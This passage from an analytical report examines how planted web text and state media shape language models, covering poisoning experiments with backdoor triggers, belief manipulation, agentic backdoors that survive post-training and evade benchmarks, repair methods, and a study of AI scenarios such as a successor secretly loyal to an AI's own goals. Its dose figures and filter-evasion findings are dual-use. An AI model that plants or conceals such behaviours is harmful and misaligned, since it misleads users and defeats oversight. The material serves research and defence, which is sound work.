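Germany's total is 126,710 a month, which implies about 704,000 answers on Ukraine before the last multiplication. According to the project's figures, about 4 per cent of Germans, or roughly 3.3 million people, use chatbots for news, so the project assumes about one Ukraine question a month for every five of them. The calculation is cautious in one respect, because it counts only one visit per person per month. If people came weekly, the total would be about four times as high.

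The Google Trends step could give a figure that is too high or too low. Google Trends shows how popular a topic is relative to the topics it is compared with. The project illustrates its method with an imaginary world where people search for only two things, but with real searches Ukraine's share depends on which other topics are included.

The 0.18 is the weakest factor because it doesn't measure influence. Maristany de las Casas counted any answer that cited a Russian state-attributed source, whether or not it presented the source's claims as true. Two-thirds of his questions were biased or malicious, including requests for evidence that Ukraine was prolonging the war for profit. Using his 11 per cent rate for neutral questions instead lowers the EU total to about 308,000. Only two links in his audit led to the Pravda network. If they were in separate answers, the same multiplication gives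 about 19,000 Pravda citations a month.

The project calls its total a conservative baseline, but that holds only for the assumptions that push the number down.

### Separating training from retrieval

Anyone who has the corpus can search it for a suspect source. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026) searched for openly state-controlled media by matching a database of outlets against FineWeb, a large collection of web text for training language models. It found 118 million articles, and state media made up 17.8 per cent of all the Uyghur web data. A search can't show whether those articles changed a model.

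To test what a chatbot learned from its training data, researchers have to switch off live search. The Institute of the Estonian Language did this in a benchmark described in The Decoder's *How easily can Russian propaganda fool AI models?*. It put 75 questions in three languages to 60 models, and Anthropic's Claude models scored highest. Another Claude model graded the answers, which might have biased the results in their favour, although disinformation experts had validated the grading. A larger problem is that post-training can mask what a model learned in pretraining.

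Base models avoid that difficulty. DFRLab's text-completion test used one, but it measured only recall. To find out which claims a model favours, researchers can give it a neutral sentence to finish, such as "The country that fired the missile was", and compare the probabilities of two endings:

lean = log P(false ending) − log P(true ending)

A positive number means that the model assigns a higher probability to the false ending. Researchers would need to average over many sentences, since small changes in wording can shift the result.

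The claims must also predate the model's cutoff. In *RealFactBench* (2025), GPT-4o judged 70.07 per cent of claims from before 2024 correctly, but only 48.74 per cent of claims newer than its training data. An auditor who tests a model on this month's propaganda with search off will therefore mostly measure its lack of knowledge about recent events. Newer claims are still useful as a control, because the model can't have learned them. If it accepts 20 per cent of old claims and 20 per cent of comparable new ones, there is no sign that training made it more likely to accept the old ones. But training data also contains rebuttals. NPR reports research suggesting that fact-checks can greatly improve a model's answers once they enter its training data, so the effects of propaganda and rebuttals could cancel out in this comparison.

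The surest remedy is a comparison model trained in the same way on the same corpus, minus the suspect source. The developers of TildeOpen could make one by training a second model with the sanctioned domains left in. Let S be the average lean on claims that the source published, and C the average lean on similar false claims that it didn't. Then

effect of the source = (S with source − S without) − (C with source − C without)

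Subtracting the change in C removes any general difference between the two models, such as one being slightly better at history. Researchers should repeat both training runs, because two models trained on the same data in a different order will still differ a little.

Such a test needs many more questions than the audits used. If researchers score answers as right or wrong, they need roughly 700 independent questions per model to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a rise in false answers from 10 to 15 per cent. Asking the same 13 questions 32 times doesn't provide that many independent questions.

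Pravda copies its articles from elsewhere, so a corpus without its domains still contains many of its claims. Comparing models trained with and without those domains would measure what Pravda's copies add to the effect of the originals. To measure the effect of the claims themselves, researchers would have to remove every copy and translation, which is harder and risks removing the fact-checks that quote them.

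Training a large model twice is very expensive. Researchers could save most of the cost by starting both versions from the same partly trained model, as long as its training data hadn't included the source, and then training only one of them on the suspect text. This would measure the effect of text introduced late in training, which may be stronger than the effect of the same pages scattered through the whole run.

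## How many planted documents it takes to change a model

Several teams have planted text in a corpus and then trained models on it, so they know exactly which documents each model saw. Their experiments help a snapshot-taker judge how large a flood must be to affect a model. Collecting more genuine text weakens a flood if the effect depends on the planted documents' share of the corpus, but gives no protection if it depends on their number.

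### The 250-document result

The largest of these experiments comes from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) describes planting a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only when a particular trigger phrase is present. In this case, the behaviour was writing gibberish. Each planted document began with up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, followed by the trigger and several hundred random tokens (the words and word fragments that language models work with).

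The team trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch. They trained each size on about 20 tokens of text per parameter, a common rule for making the best use of a fixed computing budget, and also trained the two smaller sizes on half and double that amount. This made eight combinations of model size and amount of data. For each combination, they tried 100, 250 and 500 planted documents and trained three models for each number, for a total of 72 models.

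To score a model, they gave it 300 ordinary passages, with and without the trigger at the end, and measured the perplexity of what it wrote next:

perplexity = exp(−average log probability of each token)

Fluent text has low perplexity because each token is fairly predictable from the ones before it. The team counted a rise in perplexity of more than 50 as a successful attack. The average rise exceeded 200 at every model size with 250 planted documents, but the attack failed at every size with 100.

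The 13-billion-parameter model trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest one, yet 250 documents were enough for both. A planted document averaged 1,680 tokens, so the planted share of the largest model's data was

250 × 1,680 = 420,000 tokens
420,000 / 260 billion = 0.00016 per cent

The same documents made up 0.0035 per cent of the 600-million-parameter model's training data. Charts in Anthropic's own account of the work show that the backdoor started working at a similar point in each run. The two largest models began producing the gibberish after training on about 100 to 125 planted documents. The smallest model needed somewhat more, which is why the paper's title includes "near-constant".

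Souly and colleagues then tried a different backdoor to check whether the result held only for gibberish. They resumed training Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters, from a published copy saved halfway through its original training. The new trigger made the model switch from English to German. Although the planted share ranged from 0.1 to 5 per cent, success again depended on how many planted examples the model had seen.

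In one version of the test, however, where batches were made up entirely of planted text, the switch became reliable after about four batches of 1,024 examples, or roughly 4,100 examples rather than 250. That probably overstates the number needed, because the team also found that crowding planted examples into the same batch wastes some of them. But it suggests that 250 applies to one simple behaviour and that other behaviours take different numbers.

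The same pattern appeared in fine-tuning, the further training of a finished model on a smaller dataset. GPT-3.5 Turbo needed between 50 and 90 planted examples to learn the German switch at least 80 per cent of the time, whether the dataset held 1,000 examples or 100,000.

### Why a debated question is different

Many retellings omit the trigger. PC Gamer described the finding as showing how little data someone needs to influence a model's "behaviour". *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (2026), a survey of AI security, presents as a key finding that poisoning in general depends on the number of poisoned samples rather than their share of the training data.

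Souly and colleagues never tested whether 250 pages can change a model's opinion on a question that people argue about. There is a good reason to expect that they usually can't. Suppose, very roughly, that a model's answer reflects what followed similar passages in its training data. If k planted pages give one answer and m genuine pages give another, the planted answer's weight is

k / (k + m)

No genuine page contains the made-up trigger, so m is zero however much clean text the developer adds. The planted pages only have to be numerous enough for the model to learn the pattern, and 100 evidently were too few. On a debated question, m grows with the corpus. 250 planted pages would have a weight of 0.0025 per cent against the ten million genuine pages on capital punishment in the earlier example, but 83 per cent on the question that only 50 genuine pages discuss.

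The formula is a simplification, because real models also generalise from related subjects. But it explains how the 250-document result can be true and still be weak evidence of what it takes to change a model's answers on abortion or animal farming. It also fits DFRLab's expectation that the Pravda network's influence will be clearest in languages other than English, where less training text competes with it.

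The effect of planted text on a model's general quality also seems to depend on its share. *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (2026) measures how much a model's perplexity on clean text rises when a share ε of its training tokens is corrupt, and fits the curve

relative rise in perplexity ≈ C × ε^a

The values of C and a vary with the size of the model and how long it has trained. Doubling the clean text roughly halves ε, so under this formula dilution would cut the damage by about half if a were 1 and by about 30 per cent if a were 0.5. But a model can write fluently and still give slanted answers about euthanasia, so this curve can't be used to predict a change in the opinions it expresses.

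### Four attacks at 0.1 per cent

An earlier study with some of the same authors, *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs* (Zhang, Rando and colleagues, 2024), did test opinions. The researchers trained models with between 604 million and 7 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, 0.1 per cent of which were planted. They then turned each model into a chatbot by training it first on sample answers and then to favour the better of two answers. They planted a different behaviour in each of four sets of models.

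Three of the behaviours had a trigger. The first was gibberish again, and the trigger still produced it for up to 100 per cent of prompts after post-training. The second made the chatbot repeat the text it had been given, which could expose a company's private instructions. This behaviour also survived post-training and was stronger in the larger models. The third was meant to make the chatbot comply with harmful requests, but it did not survive post-training. Poisoned models were no less safe than clean ones by the team's measure, although the trigger often made their answers incoherent.

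The fourth behaviour, which the team calls belief manipulation, is the closest to what someone flooding a values record would want, because it needs no trigger and could affect anyone who asks about the subject. Zhang and colleagues chose 50 pairs of rival products, such as HP and Epson printers, and 50 pairs with a factual answer, such as whether Mont Blanc is taller than Everest. For each pair, they planted conversations based on 40 questions that always favoured the same side, which was the wrong one for factual pairs. They kept ten more questions for testing. They counted the manipulation as successful on a question if the model gave the planted answer a higher probability than the opposite one.

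The poisoned chatbots were biased towards the planted answers on both products and facts. In one example, the 7-billion-parameter model's reply to a user listed Texas as slightly smaller than California, with a made-up area for each.

This took far more text than the gibberish backdoor did in Souly and colleagues' experiment. In a corpus the size of their largest,

0.1 per cent of 260 billion tokens = 260 million tokens
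260 million / 1,680 ≈ 155,000 documents

which is some 600 times more than 250. In Zhang and colleagues' own smaller corpus, 0.1 per cent comes to about 60,000 documents of that length.

Zhang and colleagues reduced the dose only for gibberish, which still worked at 0.001 per cent of the corpus. That is a million tokens, or about 600 documents of 1,680 tokens, so the two studies roughly agree about gibberish. For beliefs, they tested nothing below 0.1 per cent, so the smallest effective dose is unknown and the results don't show that a belief is 600 times harder to plant than a backdoor.

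### Preferences at lower doses

Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues at the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI have since tested smaller doses in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026). They wrote short question-and-answer texts that favoured Citroën over Renault, Boeing over Airbus or Pfizer over Moderna. They mixed these into web text at 0.001, 0.01 or 0.1 per cent of tokens and trained models with between 65 million and 1.3 billion parameters. They scored each model by how often it gave a higher probability to the planted preference than to its opposite, on questions that weren't in its training data. Models trained without the planted texts scored between 51 and 57 per cent.

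This table shows how many percentage points that score changed in some of the runs where the planted texts were formatted as labelled conversations between a user and an assistant. At the highest dose, an unlabelled format shifted the models almost as much before post-training. The planted token counts are calculated from the team's rule of about 40 training tokens per parameter.

| Parameters | Planted share | Planted tokens | Before post-training | After post-training |
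| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 65 million | 0.01% | 260,000 | +9.5 | +5.5 |
| 709 million | 0.001% | 284,000 | +11.1 | +1.5 |
| 65 million | 0.1% | 2.6 million | +18.6 | +7.4 |
| 709 million | 0.01% | 2.8 million | +17.6 | +2.7 |
| 1.3 billion | 0.01% | 5.2 million | +18.7 | +3.3 |
| 1.3 billion | 0.1% | 52 million | +19.0 | +2.6 |

Before post-training, the shift follows the number of planted tokens much more closely than their share. The first two rows have almost the same number of planted tokens and similar shifts, although the share differs tenfold. The next two rows show the same pattern with more planted tokens. Beyond a few million tokens, adding more makes hardly any difference.

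So a fixed amount of text can work without a trigger, but this is probably because of the subject chosen, which makes it weak support for the popular reading of the 250-document result. Very few web pages compare Citroën with Renault for driving on rough roads, so a larger corpus adds little text that contradicts the planted answers, and m in the formula above stays close to zero. The same probably applies to data voids on moral questions, where a snapshot-taker can't rely on the size of the corpus for protection.

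Even these doses are well above 250 documents. Graf and colleagues give an average length of 37.5 words for texts of this kind, or perhaps 50 tokens, so 284,000 tokens is about 5,700 documents. Each run used only 40 different texts, so each text appeared roughly 140 times at that dose and about 26,000 times at the highest. A real campaign would vary its wording more, and we can't tell from the experiment whether that would strengthen or weaken the effect.

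Medicine is a better test of whether planted claims work when genuine text contradicts them. In *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks*, Alber and colleagues (2025) simulated an attack on The Pile, a widely used training dataset that includes much medical research. According to a summary from NYU Langone, the New York hospital system, replacing as little as 0.001 per cent of the training data with misinformation significantly raised the risk of medical harm. In a 260-billion-token corpus, that is 2.6 million tokens, or about 1,500 documents of the length Souly and colleagues used.

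That is a much smaller share than Zhang and colleagues used, but a small share of the whole corpus can be a large share of the text on one topic. The supplement to the medical study lists how often each medical concept appears in The Pile. Depression, stroke and blood pressure are among the most common, and the names of particular drugs are among the rarest. Suppose text about one drug makes up 0.002 per cent of a corpus. If somebody adds misinformation about that drug equal to 0.001 per cent of the corpus, it will make up a third of the text on the drug. For a condition that takes up 0.1 per cent of the corpus, the same amount of misinformation would make up about 1 per cent.

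A defender should estimate the planted share topic by topic, because a share that looks harmless across the whole corpus can be large within one topic. A developer can look up whether a medical claim is correct, but can't do the same for a moral view. A later section covers experiments on values, including one with state-media text.

### What survives post-training

The right-hand column of Graf and colleagues' table shows more reassuring results, measured after they post-trained every model on ordinary chat and safety examples that contained nothing planted. At the highest dose, the smallest model kept about 40 per cent of its shift and the largest about 14 per cent. In the two largest models, the remaining shift was between 0.9 and 3.3 points and didn't rise steadily with the dose. Much of that could be noise, because the test had only 20 questions for each of three rivalries.

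Zhang and colleagues found that planted beliefs did persist in models up to five times larger. Possible reasons are that their planted conversations covered 100 pairs instead of one, they used different post-training data, and their largest model had less pretraining for its size. Neither team varied these factors one at a time, so it is too early to say that post-training removes planted preferences from large models.

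Backdoors may well become more persistent as models grow. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) trained models as agents, which carry out tasks on a computer instead of only writing text. They planted a trigger paired with a harmful action, again in 0.1 per cent of a 100-billion-token corpus. The behaviour survived three stages of clean post-training and was stronger at 4 billion parameters than at 1.7 billion or 0.6 billion.

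This experiment also shows the limits of the count rule. For one trigger, the team reduced the planted text to 2,500 documents, still ten times the number in Souly and colleagues' result. The harmful action then appeared on only 1.4 per cent of test prompts, compared with 20 per cent at the full dose, even though a prompt counted if any of 32 attempts produced the action. The 1.4 per cent figure is imprecise, because it comes from a single training run and a higher dose gave a lower figure. But planting an action that must persist after the model is turned into an agent clearly takes more text than making a newly pretrained model produce gibberish.

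Safety training consists largely of practice in refusing harmful requests, so it directly counteracts a backdoor that makes the model comply with them. It never includes a secret trigger for gibberish, so it doesn't teach the model to stop producing gibberish in response to one. This explains only part of the pattern across these studies. Graf and colleagues' chat examples presumably contained little about Citroën, yet most of the preference disappeared.

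Ordinary tests don't reveal a backdoor. The poisoned Pythia model scored within about one percentage point of the clean one on every benchmark the team ran, and Hu and colleagues' models also matched clean ones on prompts without the trigger. An auditor can bring out a planted opinion just by asking, but still needs a clean model for comparison, like the ones Graf and colleagues trained at each size.

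### Repair without starting again

Graf and colleagues warn that repairing a poisoned model may require retraining it from scratch. For some behaviours, less has been enough.

The simplest repair is to continue training on clean text. Souly and colleagues did this with the Pythia models that switched to German. The backdoor faded slowly, at a rate that depended on how they had spread the planted examples through training. In one test the decline was roughly logarithmic, so each reduction of the same size takes several times as much clean training as the last. The backdoor also became more precise. Right after the planting, phrases that merely resembled the trigger sometimes set it off. Clean training soon stopped that, which would have made the backdoor harder for an auditor to find by trying likely phrases.

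Training against the behaviour worked much faster. The team wrote 2,000 examples in which a user asks a question in German and the assistant replies in English. After training on these, the Pythia model almost never responded to the trigger. With GPT-3.5 Turbo, 50 to 100 such examples greatly weakened the backdoor but didn't remove it. The team didn't need to know the trigger, but they did need to know that the unwanted behaviour was answering in German, which a developer facing an unknown backdoor wouldn't know.

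For a planted opinion, the same method requires the developer to know what the model would have learned from the genuine record, which the flood has obscured. A developer who suspects that a flood has made a model too favourable to assisted dying could train it on less favourable answers, but wouldn't know how much less favourable to make them. If the developer guesses, the model ends up with the developer's opinion in place of the flooder's. Alber and colleagues have a way to check a medical model's answers against a knowledge graph, a database of established relationships between things such as drugs and diseases, but there is no agreed database of that kind for moral questions.

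Unlearning methods, which try to remove particular knowledge from a finished model, are another possibility. Souly, Zhang, Graf, Hu and their colleagues did not try them on the models they had poisoned, so their experiments do not show whether unlearning can remove a planted view without damaging related knowledge.

Removing the source from the corpus helps only if the developer then trains again, but the developer can do this from a copy of the model saved earlier in training. If 250 planted documents are scattered at random, the first will on average turn up 0.4 per cent of the way through, so going back to an entirely clean copy saves almost no training. But 100 documents weren't enough to create the gibberish backdoor, so the developer could use a copy from 40 per cent of the way through, which would have seen about that many. Finishing from there with the cleaned corpus would take 60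 per cent of the training in a full run. This is only an inference from the 72 models, since Souly and colleagues didn't try it. It also wouldn't apply as well to preferences, which in Graf and colleagues' results grow gradually with the dose, with no obvious threshold.

All these repairs depend on someone discovering the planted text. The gibberish documents are easy to find because they look unlike normal writing. Opinions in plain English are much harder to find, and Zhang and colleagues expect the beliefs they planted to get past most filters. Graf and colleagues also tested a common preparation step in which a language model rewrites web pages before training. The rewriting removed the signal from gibberish-style attacks but kept about two-thirds of the planted claims about beliefs.

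A snapshot used as a reference archive is far easier to repair than a model trained on it. If a curator discovers in 2030 that 5,000 pages came from one campaign, they can mark or remove those pages, and the next search of the archive will leave them out. This is a strong reason to keep the text outside the model.

### What nobody has tested at full scale

The largest model in any of these experiments has 13 billion parameters, and Souly and colleagues didn't put it through post-training. The largest to go through both pretraining with planted text and post-training has 7 billion. The largest tested for preferences at doses below 0.1 per cent has 1.3 billion. Llama 3.1 405B, which DFRLab tested for memorised propaganda, is about 30 times the size of the 13-billion-parameter model.

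Whether an attack needs a fixed number of documents or a fixed share of the corpus matters more as the corpus grows. In a corpus of 10 trillion tokens, 0.1 per cent would be about six million documents of 1,680 tokens each, 24,000 times as many as 250. One person could produce 250 documents in a few days, but six million would require an enormous publishing operation. Anthropic points out that getting text into the training data at all has always been the harder part, and that an attacker who could guarantee the inclusion of one page could make that page longer.

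Commercial training also differs from the experiments in ways that could raise or lower the number of planted documents needed. Developers often train on much more text per parameter than the rule Souly and colleagues used, and the team tested only double that amount, on their two smaller model sizes. Many developers also add a stage between pretraining and post-training that concentrates on high-quality sources. Hu and colleagues say its effect on planted text is unknown. It could strengthen the influence of planted pages that pass the quality filter and weaken the influence of those that don't.

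Outsiders can't afford to settle this, but developers could do it cheaply during training runs they are already paying for. Zhang and colleagues suggest inserting harmless backdoors at several known rates and checking which remain at the end of training. A developer could also plant harmless preferences, for instance between two invented brands of tea, and vary the number of planted pages and the amount of text that disagrees from pair to pair. That would measure how much contrary text it takes to cancel a flood, which is what a curator most needs to know. None of these experiments varied the amount of contrary text.

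## Whether planted text changes the values a model expresses

Suppose a chain of care homes publishes thousands of pages to influence future AI assistants. A model trained on them might repeat a false claim, such as that the chain's residents live two years longer than others their age. It might describe care homes more warmly without stating anything false. It might also give different advice, such as telling a daughter that moving her father into a home is the kindest choice.

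The false fact is the least worrying of these, because a developer can check it against death records. Text that changes a model's tone or recommendations is the main risk to a record of values. The experiments on planted documents mostly tested gibberish, factual claims and preferences between brands. Research on state media, stories about AI and party politics comes closer to values.

### Scripted news in Chinese training data

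The best evidence on tone comes from China. Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *State media control influences large language models*, a paper in Nature, looked for the effects of what they call state-coordinated media, meaning news that the government scripted or selected. Their collection has 530,694 newspaper articles from 2012 to 2022 that earlier research had traced to government scripts. It also has 198,872 articles from Xuexi Qiangguo, an app that teaches Xi Jinping's political thought. They ran six studies:

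| Study | What the team compared | Result | Kind of evidence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Chinese web pages in a training dataset with state-coordinated articles | 1.64% of pages share passages with them; 0.13% share passages with Chinese Wikipedia | Description of one dataset |
| 2 | Commercial models' recall of state phrases and of common web phrases | 3% to almost 10% of state phrases, at least as high as for web phrases | Indirect sign of what is in the training data |
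| 3 | A small model with and without extra training on scripted news | Warmer answers about China almost 80% of the time; 50% would mean no change | Causal, for that model |
| 4 | GPT-3.5's answers in Chinese and in English | Chinese answer warmer 75.3% of the time on China, 52.8% on other subjects | Causal for language, not for state media |
| 5 | The same comparison with real users' questions | Same direction | Causal for language, not for state media |
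| 6 | Answers about 37 countries in the national language and in English | Warmer where the press is less free | Correlational |

For the first study, the team searched the 189 million Chinese pages in CulturaX, an open collection of cleaned web text built from Common Crawl. They compared each page's five-word sequences with those in the state-coordinated articles, scored the overlap from 0 (nothing shared) to 1 (identical), and counted scores of at least 0.2 as matches. Two research assistants read a sample of pairs that scored between 0.2 and 0.3. One thought 85.6 per cent of the pairs showed copying, either from one text to the other or from a shared source, and the other thought 94.8 per cent did.

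About 3.1 million pages matched, but most share only some passages with a state article and are not necessarily propaganda. A matching page might be a local notice full of official stock phrases or a company website that reposts a news item. The match rate is much higher for political pages, at between 3.28 and 23.98 per cent depending on the leader or institution mentioned. Pages about football or the weather match at about the overall rate.

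Waight and colleagues also report that the matches outnumber pages from Chinese-language Wikipedia 41 to 1. That comparison overstates the gap because it identifies state material by its wording but Wikipedia by its web address, so it misses copies of Wikipedia on other sites. When the team searched for Wikipedia's wording in the same way, the ratio fell to about 12 to 1.

Of the matched pages, 12.2 per cent came from a known government or news domain, compared with 7.64 per cent of all Chinese pages. The true share is probably somewhat higher, because the team's list of domains is incomplete. Even so, most of the scripted wording reached the dataset through other websites, so blocking the known domains would miss it.

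The second study tested models on 1,000 phrases of 20 words that were especially typical of state-coordinated text. The team gave each model the first ten words of a phrase and checked whether it completed the rest almost exactly. GPT-3.5, GPT-4, GPT-4o and two Claude 3 models all completed some of the phrases. Because the team chose the phrases that a model would be most likely to memorise, the completion rates of 3 to 10 per cent don't show how much of the training data came from the Chinese state. As with Llama and the RT article, a model can also reproduce a slogan without expressing support for it.

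### Training a model on the scripts

The third study is the only one of the six in which researchers changed a model's training data. They continued the pretraining of Llama 2 13B, an open Meta model trained on very little Chinese text, on up to 64,000 documents. They trained one copy on scripted news, a second on unscripted news from state-controlled papers, matched to the scripted articles by broad topic, year and length, and a third on ordinary Chinese web pages with the state-coordinated ones removed. They then gave every copy the same short post-training on about 6,700 sample instructions and answers, mostly in English.

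They put 144 questions about Chinese leaders, institutions and politics to each copy in Chinese, and had GPT-4o compare its answers with those of a Llama 2 that had received only the post-training:

win rate = questions on which the retrained model's answer is more favourable / all questions

After 6,400 scripted articles, the win rate was almost 80 per cent. The win rate measures how often the model's answer was more favourable to the Chinese government than the answer it was compared with, not how many answers were favourable. If training made every answer very slightly more favourable, the win rate would be close to 100 per cent, although a reader might not notice any difference.

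Some of the differences were large. When asked whether China is an autocracy, the original model said yes, while the model trained on 64,000 scripted articles said that China is a democratic country whose socialist system reflects "people's democracy". The team also had GPT-4o rate each answer on its own, and the scripted news again produced the largest rise in favourable answers.

All three kinds of Chinese text made the model more favourable to the government. Scripted news had the largest effect, and the fact that it exceeded that of other state-controlled news is good evidence that the wording of the scripts matters, not just the subjects Chinese papers cover. The effect of ordinary web pages is harder to interpret. Chinese people may write more warmly about their own country than foreigners do, but they also write under censorship, so these pages weren't free of state influence either.

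The number of articles needed to change a commercial model's tone could be lower or higher than 6,400. The team first tested the model after 6,400 articles, so fewer might have been enough. But conditions were ideal for the scripts. The model was trained on them last, with nothing else mixed in, and had seen little earlier Chinese text that could contradict them. At the team's limit of 512 tokens per document, 6,400 articles total at most 3.3 million tokens. The brand preferences in Graf and colleagues' study also reached nearly their full strength at a few million tokens, again on a subject with little competing text.

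The effect was strongest in Chinese and weaker in English. It carried over to languages that share characters with Chinese, especially Japanese. A snapshot in one language can therefore affect a model's answers in another, though less strongly.

### The same question in two languages

Outsiders can't retrain ChatGPT without Chinese state media to see what changes, so Waight and colleagues asked commercial models the same questions in Chinese and English. They reasoned that a question in Chinese draws more heavily on Chinese training data. They then translated each pair of GPT-3.5's answers into a single language so that the nine research assistants comparing them couldn't tell which answer was originally in Chinese.

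The assistants found the Chinese answer more favourable to China 75.3 per cent of the time. On other subjects the figure averaged 52.8 per cent, close to an even split, but the assistants leaned clearly towards the Chinese answer on some of those questions and towards the English one on others.

Larger models showed a bigger gap. Another model judged the Chinese answer about China to be warmer 72.6 per cent of the time for GPT-3.5 and 84.0 per cent for GPT-4o. The figures were 68.8 per cent for Claude 3 Sonnet and 88.2 per cent for the larger Claude 3 Opus. These models are now old, but the team reports that the results also hold for models that were current when the paper came out.

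This design shows that the language of the question changes the answer, but it can't show that state media are the reason, since Chinese and English training data differ in many other ways. In the Llama experiment, ordinary web pages also made the model friendlier to the government. *Large Means Left* (Exler, Schutera and colleagues, 2025) found that the language of the question also affects the views that models express on the positions of German parties, where government-scripted text is an unlikely explanation.

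The fifth study used questions that people had typed into a chatbot or posted on Chinese question-and-answer sites, and found the same pattern. In 46 of 98 sampled Chinese-language chatbot conversations about Chinese politics, the user asked for a piece of writing, often a school essay or a work document. Some of that writing probably ends up online, so a snapshot with a late cutoff could include the state's phrasing a second time, in text that students and office workers published under their own names.

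The last study compared 37 countries, including Vietnam, Türkiye and Sweden, that are each home to at least 70 per cent of the world's speakers of their national language. In countries where the World Press Freedom Index rates the press as less free, answers in the national language were more favourable to the country than answers in English. In the countries with the freest press, the answers differed little between the two languages, or were slightly more critical in the national language.

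The team asked 4,941 questions, but the sample for judging the link with press freedom is 37 countries, only six of which are in the index's worst category. Countries with a controlled press also tend to differ from the others in wealth, in how much of their public writing is online and perhaps in how people talk about their nation. The team did rule out the explanation that some languages simply produce warmer answers about everything, because the pattern generally didn't appear in questions about the United States and China.

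Together, the six studies make a good case that state media have affected commercial models, mainly because the Llama experiment shows that the mechanism works and the other studies find the effects we would expect from it. They don't show how much of the gap between languages comes from state media. A developer could measure that by training two models, one with the matched pages and one without them.

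### A tilt with no campaign behind it

The newspaper scripts written in China in 2012 were not meant to influence chatbots, and Waight and colleagues call the influence so far "indirect and unintentional". This makes the case more troubling for a snapshot than the Pravda network is, because several of the defences described earlier assume an attacker who wants to reach AI systems.

An early cutoff doesn't help, because a snapshot from October 2022 would include almost the whole decade of scripted articles. Hashes and a secret cutoff date don't help against any flood that stays online, including this one. A search for bursts of new pages would probably miss output that a state has kept up for years.

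Censorship is a further problem, because a government can delete pages as well as plant them. Suppose 1,000 people in a country approve of a policy and 1,000 oppose it, and each writes one page. The government plants 500 approving pages and deletes 800 critical ones, which leaves a record that is 88 per cent in favour. If an auditor removes every planted page, the record is still 83 per cent in favour, since 1,000 approving pages remain against 200 critical ones. An auditor who only looks for planted text would therefore miss most of the tilt in this example.

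Commercial pressure also leads independent newspapers to increasingly put their articles behind paywalls or block the archives, while state outlets don't need subscribers and can leave theirs open to every crawler. Waight and colleagues expect an institution's influence to be greatest when it publishes a great deal, repeats its key phrases consistently and writes in a language that has little other text online and few speakers elsewhere. A curator could use those conditions to decide which parts of a snapshot to examine first, and would check the state media of Turkmenistan or Tajikistan well before anything in English.

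### Text about how AI behaves

Waight and colleagues measured tone. *Alignment Pretraining*, by Tice and colleagues, comes closer to measuring conduct. It tests whether training on text about AI systems changes the choices a model makes when it is told that it is an AI system. Tice and colleagues trained four versions of a 6.9-billion-parameter model on about 550 billion tokens each. The first version was trained on ordinary web text. For the second, they removed as much discussion of AI as a list of blocked terms could catch. For the other two, they added made-up articles, stories and lecture notes in which AI systems faced high-stakes decisions. The systems behaved well in one set and badly in the other.

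Each set made up about 1 per cent of the training text, or 5.5 billion tokens in roughly 7.5 million documents. The team tested the models on 4,174 short scenarios with two possible actions. In one, an AI designing its successor can make the new system loyal to its developers or secretly loyal to the AI's own goals. The added text included about 2,800 matching documents for each of about two-thirds of the scenarios. The team wrote no documents for the rest, to test whether the effect carried over to new situations.

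These are the percentages of misaligned choices before post-training:

| Training text | Scenarios with matching documents | New scenarios |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary web text | 45 | 40 |
| Most discussion of AI removed | 31 | 22 |
| Plus text about badly behaved AI | 51 | 40 |
| Plus text about well-behaved AI | 9 | 6 |

The 51 per cent in the third row is close to the 50 per cent a model would score by picking at random, and on new scenarios the bad examples made no difference. The good examples had a far larger effect, which carried over to the new scenarios. The study therefore gives weak support to the fear that stories about evil AI will create evil AI, and much stronger support to the idea that text can teach a model which choice an AI is supposed to make.

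That second finding isn't entirely reassuring for someone guarding a record of values, because the added documents worked by showing an AI that considers an action, rejects it and explains why. A government could publish stories in the same form, in which a responsible AI declines to help people organise a protest because public order comes first. A filter that looks for hostile or alarming text about AI would let these stories through. Nobody has tested such stories, and the team has no clear explanation for why its good and bad examples had different effects. Well-intentioned people already produce text to influence models. A group called Hyperstition, for example, supplied hundreds of thousands of stories about well-behaved AI for some of the later experiments.

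Post-training reduced the differences but didn't remove them. Tice and colleagues gave every version the same 2.15 million sample conversations and 270,000 pairs of better and worse answers. When they told the models to be helpful, honest and harmless, the version trained with good examples chose the misaligned action 9 per cent of the time, compared with 34 per cent for the version trained on ordinary web text. The version trained with bad examples also did better than the ordinary one. One possible reason is that a model with a clear idea of bad conduct is easier to train to avoid it.

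Timing also mattered. The team got most of the benefit by adding 500 million tokens of good examples in the last 1 per cent of training before post-training. After post-training, that model chose the misaligned action 15.2 per cent of the time, compared with 13.2 per cent for the model trained on ten times as many such tokens spread over all of training. When the team added the bad examples late, the harm did last through post-training.

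An outsider who posts pages on the web can't choose when a model is trained on them, but the developer can. Many developers reserve a late stage of training for high-quality sources, and a carefully curated snapshot of human values would be an obvious candidate for it. Any planted pages in the snapshot would then reach the model when they have the most influence.

These results are all multiple-choice answers from small models. Tice and colleagues note that models of this size can't carry out the long tasks in which an AI could deceive or sabotage anyone. They also trained each version only once because of the cost, so a difference of a few points could be chance. A drop from 45 to 9 per cent is almost certainly not chance.

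### Political leaning in the data and in the answers

Ordinary political text also leans one way, to the left. For *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025) sampled documents from the training data of three open model families and had language models classify them as left-leaning, right-leaning or neutral. In Dolma 3, the main pretraining dataset of the OLMo 3 models, 3.84 per cent of documents leaned left and 2.17 per cent leaned right. Across the four pretraining datasets, there were between 1.66 and 2.55 left-leaning documents for every right-leaning one. The classifier missed more left-leaning documents than right-leaning ones, so the real gap may be wider.

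The team then compared the data with the models' opinions on eight issues, such as migration, welfare and the environment. For the data, they scored each issue as

stance = (documents in support − documents opposed) / (documents in support + documents opposed)

The models gave 2,160 answers to each of 239 statements from European voting-advice websites, with many different wordings. The two sets of scores rose and fell together from issue to issue, with an average correlation of 0.88, where 1 would be a perfect match.

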